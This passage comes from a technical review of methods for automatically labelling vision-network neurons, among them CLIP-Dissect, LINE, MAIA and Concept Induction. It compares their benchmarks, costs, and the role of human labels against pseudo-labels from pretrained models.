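The language model receives only the captions, so anything that BLIP leaves out is lost. One neuron seemed to respond to animal ears, but the method's label left out the ears and wrongly described the animals as resting. The method also failed to identify the line patterns that another neuron responded to, because the lines were part of plants and other natural objects. For a neuron with several unrelated concepts or none, it tended to give a generic label such as "patterned items". The method takes about 39 seconds per neuron, or 42 hours for the five layers that CLIP-Dissect labelled in under four minutes.

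### LINE

Describe-and-Dissect makes one pass, so it can't try again if none of its five phrases is right. LINE, by Zaigrajew and colleagues, refines its explanation over several rounds. It keeps a scoreboard of concepts, each scored by the neuron's average activation on five generated images. In each round, the language model Llama 3.1 8B uses the scoreboard to propose a new concept, Stable Diffusion XL generates images of it, and the concept and its score are added to the scoreboard. After ten rounds, the language model tries to summarize the three best concepts in a more general one. The highest-scoring concept becomes the explanation.

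For one neuron in a scene classifier, the search included these steps:

| Round | Concept | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | "pool table" | 0.88 |
| Start | "dumbbell" | 0.72 |
| Start | "barbell" | 0.62 |
| 2 | "flat surface" | 0.11 |
| 3 | "weightlifting" | 1.46 |
| 10 | "weight bar" | 0.64 |
| Summary | "table-based exercise" | 0.66 |

The language model first proposed flat surfaces as the common element, which the low activation ruled out. It then proposed concepts related to exercise, but none scored higher than "weightlifting". Three of its ten proposals were already on the starting scoreboard, and the search never established why pool tables had scored so well. If the neuron is polysemantic, with one role for gyms and another for games rooms, LINE would report only the gym role.

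Zaigrajew and colleagues tested LINE on 100 neurons from each of six networks. They used CoSy, a benchmark that generates images of the proposed concept and compares the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. Its two scores are an AUC and the difference between the average activations on the two sets, measured in standard deviations. As a check that uses only real images, they also used SigLIP, a newer model of the same type as CLIP, to score each image's similarity to the explanation, and calculated the correlation between these scores and the neuron's activations.

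| Method | AUC | Difference in activation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE, starting concepts only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| LINE, top three concepts | 0.96 | 3.86 | 0.072 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT, one concept | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| INVERT, up to three concepts | 0.88 | 2.25 | 0.051 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

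LINE leads on CoSy partly because its selection procedure resembles the benchmark's test. LINE selects the concept whose generated images activate the neuron most, and CoSy then tests that concept with images from the same generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, FLUX, its AUC fell to 0.93 and its difference in activation fell to 3.41, but it still scored higher than the other methods.

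The correlations, however, are close to zero for every method, so none of these explanations predicts much of what a neuron does across ordinary images. A software bug spoiled Describe-and-Dissect's results on two of the six networks, but on the other four its average correlation was 0.058, slightly above LINE's 0.056. INVERT, which relies on human-labelled images, had slightly higher correlations than LINE once it could combine three concepts, but LINE's were higher still when it also combined three.

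LINE is also slow. It took 381 to 534 seconds per neuron, depending on the network. The image generator accounted for 88% of the computing time. At the rate measured for ResNet-50, the five layers in the earlier comparison would take more than 18 days on one graphics processor.

### Agents and contrasting images

In LINE, the program fixes the order of the steps and the language model only supplies concepts. MAIA (Shaham et al., 2024) instead lets a model that handles both images and text choose the experiments. The model writes short Python programs that can retrieve the images with the highest activations, generate new images, edit existing ones and run any of them through the network. For example, it could erase the boat from a picture of a lake and check whether the activation drops. In the version that *AnyBottle* (2026) ran, the model has up to 25 rounds before it must give its final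 description.

This freedom makes MAIA less dependable. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran it with GPT-4o, about 30 neurons across two networks had no description after the first attempt. Three smaller open models could not do the task at all because they wrote code that would not run and lost track of the images in long prompts. By October 2026, *AnyBottle* had a shortened set of instructions for models that run locally.

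A simpler way to separate concepts that occur together is to find contrasting images in the probing dataset. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) give the example of a neuron for cartons that gets the label "cat" because cats like to sit in boxes. For each image that strongly activates the neuron, they take the images with below-average activation and find the one CLIP rates as most similar. For a cat in a box, this may be a cat without a box. They then show both sets of images to a vision-language model and ask what is in the first set but not the second.

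They apply the same idea when they score the candidate labels. If φ⁺ is CLIP's list of numbers for the activating image and φ⁻ the list for its partner, they replace φ⁺ with

φ⁺ − γ⟨φ⁺, φ⁻⟩φ⁻,

where ⟨φ⁺, φ⁻⟩ is the similarity between the two. This removes some or all of what the images share, depending on γ, which lies between 0 and 1. If "carton" and "cat" overlap in CLIP's representation, a high γ also removes part of the right answer. Bouanani and colleagues report more specific and more accurate labels than with activating images alone.

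Methods based on human labels have always compared images that activate a neuron with images that don't. IoU and AUC both penalise a concept for appearing in images that leave the neuron inactive. CLIP-Dissect's score leaves out these images, and Describe-and-Dissect uses none until it tests the phrases it has generated.

### What "label-free" means

Oikarinen and Weng say that CLIP-Dissect works "without the need for any labeled data or human examples". This is true of the search itself. A user can add a concept just by adding a word to a text file, whereas Network Dissection would need new masks.

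CLIP's scores still depend on human work, because CLIP learned from images and texts that people put together. BLIP and Stable Diffusion also learned from images with text. These texts are a loose form of label, and they presumably mention what the writer found interesting more often than the background or the texture of a surface. The human work was done for another purpose and on a much larger scale than for Broden, and the researcher can use it without collecting new labels.

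Several of these methods need no new concept labels but still use conventional labels at some point, so "label-free" is not quite accurate. LINE fills its first scoreboard by running 50 labelled photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes through the network, then taking the five classes with the highest activations and five at random. The best of these starting concepts already achieves most of LINE's result, as the benchmark table shows. *Linear Explanations* adjusted its pseudo-labels to agree with human labels on ImageNet, and Oikarinen and Weng compared scoring rules on output neurons, whose correct descriptions are ImageNet's class labels.

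Human annotators and pretrained models make different kinds of errors. If an annotator overlooks a swimming pool in one image, the other images of pools can outweigh the mistake. If CLIP represents a concept poorly, it will mislabel most images that show it, and adding more images will not help. A check that relies on a similar model may miss the error too. Zaigrajew and colleagues point out that when the generator cannot depict a concept, LINE gives the concept a low score even if it is correct. CoSy would do the same if it used that generator.

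### Where the pretrained models fall short

Oikarinen and Weng, like Zaigrajew and colleagues, acknowledge that their methods may fail on specialised images. Bai and colleagues, for example, applied Describe-and-Dissect to a network that classifies satellite images by land cover. The most common concept was "fishing", which covered 42% of the neurons in one layer. Removing all of these neurons did not change the network's accuracy on any of its ten classes, and Bai and colleagues conclude that the neurons are irrelevant to the task. But the neurons may be inactive on satellite images. In that case, "fishing" describes whichever ordinary photographs activated them most, since the probing dataset included those too.

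Removing another group of neurons in the same layer, labelled "pink" or "purple", reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%. Bai and colleagues call these colours spurious cues, but colour is a reasonable way to tell a forest from a lake. The labels correctly identified colour but could not show what the colours represented in a satellite image, which someone who works with such images might have known.

One remedy is to use a model specialised for the field. Bouanani and colleagues did this for neurons in a network that classifies skin lesions, replacing the general CLIP with WhyLesion-CLIP, a version for skin images. In fields without such a model, researchers would first need a large set of images with expert descriptions, so they would again depend on human annotation.

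Small parts and textures are hard to label even in ordinary photographs. CLIP-Dissect averages the activation map and compares whole images, so it cannot locate the part of an image that activates the neuron. It labelled a neuron for stripes "zebra" and did not identify a neuron for white backgrounds at all. It did identify a neuron that responds to printed text, which MILAN did not, even though MILAN uses the activation map's spatial information.

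Describe-and-Dissect crops images so that the captions describe the relevant part, and Bai and colleagues show neurons for which this removed irrelevant details. Zaigrajew and colleagues believe that cropping hurts more than it helps, because the fragments are hard to caption and lead to vague phrases such as "various perched creatures". Neither view has strong evidence, since Bai and colleagues rely on selected examples and Zaigrajew and colleagues are explaining a low score after the fact. Marking the region without cutting it out may work better. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports early results in which adding heatmaps to the images typically raised F1 by about 0.2. F1 here measures how well a description separates activating samples from others.

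A newer model does not necessarily solve these problems. When Bai and colleagues replaced BLIP with its successor, BLIP-2, most descriptions stayed similar, but for some early-layer neurons BLIP-2 missed simple visual features that BLIP had identified.

The word list is the remaining human choice. A longer list of common words helped CLIP-Dissect, as the earlier table shows, but not nearly as much as a list that contained the right answers. The list can also affect comparisons between methods. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that CoSy's original tests had added class names from ImageNet and Places365 to the lists of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which raised their scores. They removed these names for the comparison with LINE. Longer lists also have a drawback in CLIP-Dissect. Because the probabilities for each image add up to 1, adding "lake", "river" and "pool" lowers the probability of "water",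 even though the image contains as much water as before.

Generating labels as free text reduces this dependence. When Zaigrajew and colleagues cut LINE's starting list from 1,000 class names to 100, the method's AUC fell by at most 0.06, and the language model's proposals made up as much as 58% of the final labels. But LINE still needs a useful starting point. For a unit that responds to something like graduation gowns, none of the ImageNet classes on the scoreboard helped the language model find that concept, and the search ended with one that activated the unit only weakly.

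## Knowledge base, CLIP and GPT-4 compared on one network

Comparisons between these methods usually come from the developers of one of them, who also choose the network, the images and the word list. Dalal and colleagues (2024) also developed one of the three methods they compared, but they ran all three on the same neurons and put all the labels through the same test. Their method, Concept Induction, uses a knowledge base to reason over human tags. CLIP-Dissect needs no tags. The third method gives the human tags to the language model GPT-4, which suggests a label. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same results at greater length and adds an analysis of how often the labels mislead.

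They conclude that Concept Induction performs best. Their figures only partly support this, because GPT-4 did better on several of them.

### The network and its tags

The network is a ResNet50V2, a convolutional network pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. Dalal and colleagues trained it further on 6,187 ADE20K images to sort scenes into ten classes. Six are kinds of room, such as kitchens and bathrooms, and the rest are streets, highways, skyscrapers and building facades. They picked classes with many images and deliberately included some that share objects. The network classified 86% of validation images correctly, the highest accuracy of the six networks they tried.

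They set out to explain the 64 neurons in a dense layer, the last layer before the output. Each neuron in this layer receives input from every neuron in the previous layer and outputs a single number per image. They chose this layer because late neurons tend to respond to whole objects, which their knowledge base has names for, while early ones tend to respond to lines and textures. They ran 1,370 ADE20K images through the network. Fourteen neurons never activated, which left 50 to explain.

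The object tags served only to generate labels, and the network never received them. The knowledge base listed the objects in each image but not the name of the scene. For a photograph of a kitchen, Concept Induction therefore had only a list of objects, such as a door, a tap and a saucepan. But the network had learned to tell kitchens from bathrooms, so its neurons may well respond to whole scenes.

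### Concept Induction

Concept Induction is a form of automated reasoning that looks for a description fitting one set of examples but not another. Its inputs are a set P of positive examples, a set N of negative examples and a knowledge base K. Ideally, it finds a class expression E, such as "road AND car", for which K implies that every example in P belongs to E but does not imply this for any example in N. If no such expression exists, the program returns the closest ones it can find.

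For each neuron, Dalal and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. Find the neuron's highest activation over the 1,370 images.
2. Put every image that reaches at least 80% of this value in P, and every image that reaches at most 20% in N. Leave out the images in between.
3. Link the tags of these images to the hierarchy of about 2 million Wikipedia classes.
4. Run ECII (Efficient Concept Induction from Individuals), a program that finds class expressions and ranks them by a score called coverage. The top expression becomes the label.

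ECII takes shortcuts in its search, because a more thorough program could not cope with a hierarchy of this size. Its score is

coverage(E) = (|{p ∈ P : K ⊨ E(p)}| + |{n ∈ N : K ⊭ E(n)}|) / |P ∪ N|,

where K ⊨ E(p) means that the knowledge base implies that image p belongs to E. In words, coverage is the number of positive images that the label fits, plus the number of negative images that it does not fit, divided by the number of images in both sets.

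In the invented example of eight images from the first section, the highest activation is 9.1, so a positive image needs at least 7.28. The lake, the waterfall and the ferry qualify. The method ignores the swimming pool, which falls just short at 7.2. The other four images are negative. "Water" fits all three positive images and none of the negative ones, so its coverage is 7/7, or 1. "Boat" fits two of the positive images and one negative image, the trailer, which gives (2 + 3)/7, or 0.71. "Outdoors" fits all three positive images but three of the four negative ones too, which gives (3 + 1)/7, or 0.57.

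Of the 50 labels, 33 join two classes with AND. For example, "footboard, chain" for neuron 49 means images that show both.

### Testing the label of neuron 1

To test a label, Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for it and treated the results as target images, meaning images that show the concept. They ran 80% of these images through the network and called the label confirmed if at least 80% of those activated the neuron. They then tested the confirmed labels on the remaining images.

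For neuron 1, ECII returned "cross_walk", with a coverage of 0.994. The search produced 233 images. Of the 186 used in the main test, 165 (88.7%) activated the neuron, compared with 28.9% of the images for all other labels. In the second test, 43 of the remaining 47 activated it. The median activation was 4.13 for those 47 images and 0 for the other images. A Mann–Whitney test, which ranks the activations of both groups together, gave a z-score of −8.92, so the difference is almost certainly not due to chance.

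Most of the crosswalk images that failed to activate neuron 1 were computer-generated, and one showed mostly sky and a sign. Some images of central reservations, fire hydrants, and roads with cars did activate it, so the neuron may respond to streets in general. GPT-4 labelled it "Street Scene", which did about as well as "cross_walk". The neuron was activated by 92.1% of the target images for "Street Scene" and 29.9% of the others.

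The threshold for counting a neuron as activated is unclear. According to a note under the results, an image counts only if it produces more than 80% of the neuron's maximum activation, but the reported figures rule this out. For neuron 22, labelled "skyscraper", 56% of the other images supposedly passed this threshold, yet their median activation was 0.33, compared with 4.42 for images of skyscrapers. The later error analysis also lists the same percentages, such as 89.024% for "building", in a column for any activation above zero. A label could therefore pass on very weak activations, and the 80% rule doesn't account for how many other images also activate the neuron.

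### Why high coverage did not guarantee a good label

All 50 labels had a coverage of at least 0.96, but 30 of them failed the test. The average coverage of these 30 was 0.993, the same as for the 20 that passed. In the most extreme case, neuron 60, the label "paper_towels, jar" had a coverage of 0.999, but none of its 87 target images activated the neuron. However, only about 1% of the other images activated it, so hardly any label could have passed.

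Much of this follows from the formula. Few images strongly activate any one neuron, so N is much larger than P, and coverage rises with every negative image that the label does not fit. With 5 positive images and 995 negative ones, a concept that appears in no image has a coverage of 0.995. Since there were at most 1,370 images, a label with a coverage of 0.999 could be wrong about as many as two of them. If only two images strongly activated neuron 60, "paper_towels, jar" could have reached this score without fitting either.

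When P is small, it is also easy to find a description that fits by chance. If the few images that most activate a neuron all show both a manhole and somebody's left arm, that combination may separate them perfectly from the rest. Neuron 59 was labelled "manhole, left_arm", but only 35% of the target images for that label activated it. Labels with two parts had a higher average coverage than single ones (0.996 compared with 0.987), but a smaller share of them passed the test (12 of 33 compared with 8 of 17). The lower pass rate may also be because odd pairs of words produce poor search results.

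Search results also matter for single-word labels. For neuron 62, ECII's top label was "sideboard", and 21% of the target images activated the neuron. For "buffet", another of ECII's top three labels, the figure was 84%. The two words mean nearly the same thing as names for furniture, but a search for "buffet" probably returns pictures of food in dining rooms. GPT-4's label for this neuron, "Dining Room", reached 95%.

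### Which method did best

Dalal and colleagues gave GPT-4 the tags of the same positive images that Concept Induction used. GPT-4 could not take the tags of all the negative images, so they included only one negative image per scene class. They asked it for three classes of objects or general scenarios that were typical of the positive images and not of the negative ones, and kept one at random. CLIP-Dissect chose its labels from the 20,000 most common English words.

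| | Concept Induction | GPT-4 | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with test results | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| Confirmed neurons | 20 | 27 | 8 |
| Distinct confirmed labels | 19 | 14 | 5 |
| Target images that activated the neuron (average) | 59% | 74% | 36% |
| Other images that activated the neuron (average) | 41% | 41% | 42% |
| Mean accuracy of linear classifiers | 0.915 | 0.876 | 0.916 |

The two averages follow from the published percentages for individual neurons and include the labels that failed.

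GPT-4 found a passing label for the most neurons. Sixteen neurons passed with both GPT-4's label and Concept Induction's, 11 passed only with GPT-4's, and 4 passed only with Concept Induction's. GPT-4 also has the largest gap between target images and other images, though this comparison is a little rough because each method's other images are the ones found for its own other labels.

Dalal and colleagues argue that repeated labels add no new insight, and they emphasise the number of distinct labels, which is highest for Concept Induction. Only one of its confirmed labels, "skyscraper", appears twice, whereas GPT-4 used "Street Scene" and "Living Room" four times each. A label shared by four neurons does not tell a user how the four differ, but if all four respond to streets, the label is correct each time, and four different labels would not be more accurate. The count also depends on wording,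 since "Kitchen" and "Kitchen Scene" count as two labels.

The number of distinct labels also varies between passages. For Concept Induction, the 2026 article gives 19 in some places and 18 in another. Nineteen labels passed the 80% rule, and all of them except "building" also passed the statistical test, leaving 18. For GPT-4, the count falls from 14 to 12 because two neurons failed the statistical test, but it should have stayed at 14 because their labels, "Living Room" and "Urban Street Scene", passed on other neurons.

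One of these two failures probably results from a typing error. For neuron 31, the article gives a z-score of −2.4 and a p-value (the probability of seeing such a difference by chance) of 0.164, but that z-score corresponds to a p-value of 0.0164, well below the usual limit of 0.05. If the correct value is 0.0164, 26 of GPT-4's 27 confirmed neurons passed, compared with 19 of 20 for Concept Induction.

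Dalal and colleagues also make a counting mistake that affects the conclusions more. They group the confirmed concepts by the share of target images that activated the neuron, and report 14 in the 90–100% range for Concept Induction and 10 for GPT-4. But they count neurons for Concept Induction and distinct labels for the other methods. If we count neurons for every method, GPT-4 has 19.

The classifier accuracies come from a different kind of test, in which Dalal and colleagues trained a classifier for each concept to tell images with the concept from images without it, using the activations of all 64 neurons. The accuracy therefore shows whether the layer as a whole carries information about the concept, and it can be high even if the label is wrong for its neuron. The linear classifiers for "paper towels" and "jar" reached 0.92 and 0.97. The one for "mississauga", a Canadian city whose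 name CLIP-Dissect gave to neuron 31, reached 0.93, although images of Mississauga activated that neuron less often than other images did.

Concept Induction and CLIP-Dissect perform about equally well on this test. CLIP-Dissect scores slightly higher with non-linear classifiers (0.926 compared with 0.915), but the difference is not statistically significant. Vague labels such as "Indoor Home Setting", which scores 0.67, lower GPT-4's average.

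Dalal and colleagues object that Concept Induction's average covers 69 concepts and CLIP-Dissect's only 22, and point out that the best 22 of the 69 average 0.960. But the best third of almost any set will have a higher average than the whole set. Concept Induction has more concepts with an accuracy of at least 0.90 (46 compared with 17), but a larger proportion of CLIP-Dissect's concepts reach that level (77% compared with 67%). The 69 concepts also differ slightly from the labels that the method produced, because the two-part labels appear as separate words. In a longer version of the 2024 paper, Dalal and colleagues also trained classifiers on 31 of the pairs, and the linear ones averaged only 0.89.

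### Did the human labels make the difference?

The comparison between Concept Induction and CLIP-Dissect does not isolate the effect of labels, because the two methods differ in much else. Concept Induction draws on about 2 million classes, while CLIP-Dissect uses 20,000 words. Unlike CLIP-Dissect, Concept Induction can combine concepts. It also uses the images that leave a neuron inactive, which CLIP-Dissect's score excludes.

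GPT-4 and Concept Induction worked from nearly the same human tags but produced very different labels. The table shows some examples. The first percentage is the share of target images that activated the neuron, and the second is the share of other images that did.

| Neuron | Concept Induction | GPT-4 | CLIP-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "cross_walk" (89%, 29%) | "Street Scene" (92%, 30%) | "restaurants" (32%, 34%) |
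| 7 | "toothbrush, pipage" (76%, 59%) | "Indoor Home Decor" (66%, 45%) | "bathroom" (93%, 44%) |
| 48 | "road" (100%, 74%) | "Urban Street Scene" (99%, 55%) | "bedroom" (9%, 60%) |
| 54 | "skyscraper" (99%, 70%) | "Home Interior" (26%, 63%) | "dining" (14%, 63%) |
| 59 | "manhole, left_arm" (35%, 22%) | "Urban Street Scene" (87%, 26%) | "buildings" (35%, 24%) |

For neuron 59, GPT-4 apparently inferred a street from the objects in it, while ECII returned two of the objects. For neuron 54, GPT-4 produced a badly wrong label from tags that gave ECII the right one. Human tags alone were not enough to produce a good label.

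GPT-4's lead may be due in large part to the kind of label it gave. The prompt allowed general scenarios, and many of its answers, such as "Bathroom" and "Kitchen", are classes that the network had learned to recognise. Such labels also suit the test, because a search for "kitchen" returns whole rooms, much like the photographs in ADE20K, whereas a search for "tap" may return a product photo on a white background. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones can process far more tags at once, so its result is a poor guide to what current language models can do with the tags.

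Both methods that used human tags confirmed many more neurons than CLIP-Dissect, but CLIP-Dissect did strangely badly, which weakens this as evidence for the value of labels. For 31 of its 48 neurons, target images activated the neuron less often than other images did. Random labels might have done as well. The word list doesn't explain why CLIP-Dissect labelled a street neuron "bedroom", since the method gave other neurons the labels "road" and "street", and CLIP can surely distinguish a street from a bedroom. The method was far more accurate in Oikarinen and Weng's own tests. Perhaps something went wrong when Dalal and colleagues ran it, such as a mismatch between images and activations. A rerun could settle this, but the published tables don't contain enough information to do so. Until then, the low score is weak evidence against pseudo-labels.

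To measure what the human tags contributed, researchers would need to run Concept Induction twice, once with human tags and once with tags from a pretrained model, and change nothing else.

### Error margins

A neuron that activates on nearly every skyscraper detects them poorly if it also activates on half of all other images. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler therefore calculated each label's error margin, the share of images without the concept that activate the neuron. They used activation thresholds of zero and 20%, 40% and 60% of the neuron's maximum. Where several neurons had related labels, they also counted the images that activated all of those neurons.

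Four neurons had "skyscraper" in their labels:

| Neurons that must be active | Skyscraper images, above zero | Other images, above zero | Other images, above 20% | Other images, above 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 99.4% | 54.9% | 21.9% | 1.0% |
| 54 | 98.7% | 70.4% | 26.9% | 7.1% |
| 63 | 94.4% | 51.6% | 20.6% | 5.8% |
| 22 and 54 | 97.2% | 47.4% | 7.9% | 0.5% |
| 22, 54 and 63 | 95.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
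| 22, 26, 54 and 63 | 80.6% | 13.1% | 0.9% | 0.02% |

The group is a much better detector than any single neuron. If all four must be active, the error margin falls to 13.1%, but the group then misses about a fifth of the skyscrapers. Three neurons miss fewer than one in twenty, at an error margin of 29.1%. Higher thresholds reduce the margins much further but must also miss more skyscrapers. We don't know how many, because the analysis gives the share of skyscraper images only for activations above zero. "Skyscraper" is an easy case, since it is one of the ten classes that the network was trained to recognise.

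Dalal and colleagues mistakenly treat the error margin as the chance that a detection is wrong. For "buffet" and neuron 62, the margin at the 20% threshold is 12.4%. They infer that when the neuron passes this threshold, it has detected a buffet, and that the detection "is wrong in at most about 12.374% of cases". But the error margin is the share of images without a buffet that activate the neuron. The chance of a wrong detection is the share of images activating the neuron that have no buffet, and this depends on how common buffets are.

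Suppose 10 out of 1,000 images show a buffet. The neuron passes the threshold on 12.4% of the other 990, or about 123 images, and on at most 10 images of buffets. P(concept | active), the share of detections that are correct, is then at most 8%, even though the error margin looks small.

Dalal and colleagues tested whether the margins hold for other images, using 1,050 images from ADE20K. They found the existing tags too incomplete, so they first had crowd workers add missing ones. Concept Induction had used the incomplete tags to generate its labels, so some of its mistakes may come from objects that the original annotators left out.

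They expected the margins to be no higher on ADE20K than on the Google images. For activations above zero, this held for 28 of the 33 labels, and the margin for the group of four skyscraper neurons fell from 13.1% to 3.0%. At the 60% threshold, it held for only 15, although most of the differences were small. For "cross_walk", the share of other images above the 40% threshold rose from 1.5% to 9.8%. ADE20K presumably contains many streets without a crosswalk, so the increase again suggests that neuron 1 responds to streets in general.

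The statistical test results are more favourable because Dalal and colleagues first selected the labels with significant differences and then tested only those, as a group. They describe the result as significant at all four thresholds, but at the 60% threshold the p-value was 0.058, just above their limit of 0.05.

### Traceable reasoning and its cost

Dalal and colleagues favour Concept Induction for its transparency as well as its accuracy. They argue that using CLIP or GPT-4 to explain a neural network means relying on another neural network that nobody fully understands. With Concept Induction, a user can trace a label back to the images, tags and hierarchy links that produced it. Dalal and colleagues recommend the method for cases where provable correctness matters most, "regardless of the cost".

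However, the proof can establish only that, given the tags, "paper_towels, jar" fits some images and not others. It doesn't show that neuron 60 responds to paper towels and jars, or that ECII, whose search takes shortcuts, found the best label. Traceability is perhaps more useful for finding out what went wrong. A user could look up the positive images for neuron 60, see how few there were, and decide that the match was probably an accident. CLIP-Dissect offers no comparable way to find out why it labelled a street neuron "bedroom".

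Dalal and colleagues also value the control that a knowledge base gives over the concept set. For a network that analyzes medical scans, experts could supply a hierarchy with terms such as "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs), which a list of common English words would lack. But such a term is only useful if someone has tagged images with it or with a more specific term below it, and in medicine the tagging would usually have to be done by a specialist.

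They acknowledge that needing tags, which may be costly to obtain, is a drawback of both Concept Induction and their GPT-4 method. They suggest pseudo-labels and active learning, in which a program selects the images most worth labelling, as possible remedies. They also note that they have tested only one layer of one network, with one dataset. Because ADE20K came with its tags, they could generate all their labels without paying for new tags. A team with untagged images would have to tag them before using Concept Induction, but could use CLIP-Dissect immediately.

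## Experiments that keep the method and change the labels

Dalal and colleagues did not run Concept Induction with pseudo-labels in place of ADE20K's human tags, but other researchers have made this kind of swap with other methods. If only the concept vectors are replaced, and the neurons, images, concept set, search and scoring rule stay the same, any change in the explanations must come from the labels. Comparing whole methods can't isolate the effect of the labels in this way.

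It is harder to tell whether the change is an improvement. IoU and many other scores are themselves calculated from labels, so new labels may also mean a new yardstick. The published experiments also differ in how much they keep fixed:

| Experiment | Labels compared | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| Oikarinen and Weng | Human class labels and pseudo-labels | Concept set |
| La Rosa and Gilpin, scene network | Human masks and model masks | Only the masks used for scoring |
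| La Rosa and Gilpin, bird network | Human masks and model masks | Images and concept set |
| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Two collections of human masks | Images and concept set |

### Class labels and pseudo-labels

The weighted sums of concepts in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* can come from either human labels or pseudo-labels. For one neuron in ResNet-50, the version with human labels gave

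activation ≈ 2.45 × "decapod crustacean" + 1.30 × "wind instrument" + 0.47,

where each concept stands for the probability that it is present in the image. The predicted activation is therefore 2.92 for a lobster (a decapod), 1.77 for a flute and 0.47 for an image with neither. The version with pseudo-labels gave

activation ≈ 4.02 × "seafood" + 3.81 × "crustacean" + 3.47 × "wind instrument" + 0.44.

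Both versions found the same two unrelated roles. Oikarinen and Weng report that the two kinds of label usually lead to similar concepts, although the weights are often higher with pseudo-labels.

The fitting procedure is the same for both:

1. Build a matrix P with one row per concept and one column per image. Each entry is the probability that the image shows the concept. With human labels, it is 0 or 1.
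2. Use 70% of the images for fitting, 10% for choosing concepts and 20% for testing.
3. Find the weights w that minimise ‖wᵀP − q‖² + λR(w), where q holds the neuron's activations and R(w) is a penalty on large weights. The penalty consists almost entirely of the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to exactly zero.
4. Build the explanation one concept at a time. Try the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights, and add the one that most improves the correlation between predicted and actual activations on the second group of images. Stop at ten concepts, or when no concept improves the correlation by at least 0.02.
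5. Fit the weights of the chosen concepts again without the penalty.

The pseudo-labels come from SigLIP, which gives each pair of image and text a similarity score s. To turn this score into a probability, Oikarinen and Weng use

P = σ(a(s + b)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. With invented values of a = 40 and b = −0.1, a similarity of 0.05 becomes a probability of 0.12, a similarity of 0.10 becomes 0.50, and a similarity of 0.15 becomes 0.88. Each concept gets its own probability, so "lake" and "water" can both be close to 1 for the same image. In CLIP-Dissect they would have to compete.

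Oikarinen and Weng chose a and b to match human labels as closely as possible on ImageNet's validation images. They added broader classes from WordNet to the original class labels, so that a terrier also counts as a dog. This calibration corrects SigLIP's probabilities if they are generally too high or too low. It can't help where SigLIP confuses one concept with another, because a and b are the same for every concept.

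To score an explanation, they had a second, larger SigLIP model estimate the probability of each concept in the test images. They then calculated the predicted activations and correlated them with the real ones. These are the average correlations for neurons in the second-to-last layer of each network (for the two vision transformers, in the last block):

| Network | Trained on | Human class labels | SigLIP pseudo-labels |
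|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.292 | 0.377 |
| ResNet-18 | Places365 | 0.339 | 0.437 |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 0.433 | 0.497 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 0.324 | 0.349 |
| ViT-L/32 | ImageNet | 0.188 | 0.218 |

Pseudo-labels did better on every network. They also did better in every layer tested, by the largest factor in the earlier ones:

| Block of layers | ResNet-50, human | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ResNet-18, human | ResNet-18, SigLIP |
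|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (earliest) | 0.101 | 0.231 | 0.138 | 0.257 |
| 2 | 0.104 | 0.218 | 0.135 | 0.280 |
| 3 | 0.131 | 0.265 | 0.159 | 0.284 |
| 4 (last) | 0.292 | 0.377 | 0.339 | 0.437 |

A second test replaced each neuron's activation with the predicted one and measured how much this disturbed the network's output. A perfect prediction would score 1, and always predicting the average activation would score 0. In the last block of ResNet-50, pseudo-labels scored 0.073 and human labels 0.043. Both scores are close to 0, so even the better explanations miss most of what these neurons contribute.

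### How much of the gap comes from the labels?

The two versions used different concept sets. The version with human labels used only the names of the dataset's classes and, for ImageNet and CIFAR-100, some broader categories. The SigLIP version also included Broden's concepts and 6,800 English nouns. This difference probably matters most in early layers, where neurons tend to respond to colours and textures that few class names describe.

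The scoring may also favour SigLIP's pseudo-labels, because the scoring model belongs to the same family. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that the two models understand concepts in similar ways. They add that human labels led to some names that the scoring model may not understand, such as "leporid", the family of rabbits and hares. They also ran several variations, which make it possible to estimate the size of these effects for the last block of ResNet-50:

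| Variation | Human class labels | Pseudo-labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 0.292 | 0.377 | 0.085 |
| Scores from CLIP instead of SigLIP | 0.255 | 0.296 | 0.042 |
| Pseudo-labels only for ImageNet's 1,000 class names | 0.292 | 0.338 | 0.045 |
| Pseudo-labels from CLIP instead of SigLIP | 0.292 | 0.324 | 0.032 |
| Exactly five concepts in every explanation | 0.314 | 0.377 | 0.063 |

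Using a scoring model from another family halves SigLIP's lead, and so does using a shorter concept set. Oikarinen and Weng did not combine these two changes. If the effects added up, the lead would shrink to about 0.002. Effects like these rarely add up exactly, but the labels themselves may account for very little of the lead.

The human labels were also the least detailed kind, since ImageNet gives each photograph one class even if it shows several things. A picture of a dog in a hat might be labelled only as a dog, while SigLIP can give both "dog" and "hat" a high probability. The experiment therefore shows that good pseudo-labels can replace class labels, but not that they can replace masks or complete lists of objects.

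SigLIP takes about 30 minutes to process the probing images, and then both versions take about four seconds per neuron. Oikarinen and Weng still consider human labels useful where they exist, because the labels make the explanations more transparent and consistent.

### Human masks and model masks

La Rosa and Gilpin similarly replaced human-drawn masks with masks generated by a model. Their method searches for logical formulas, as Mu and Andreas's did, and finds a separate formula of up to three concepts for each of five activation ranges. The user only has to list the concepts. An open-vocabulary segmentation model called CAT-Seg then assigns every pixel to the listed concept that fits it best, and the search uses the resulting masks.

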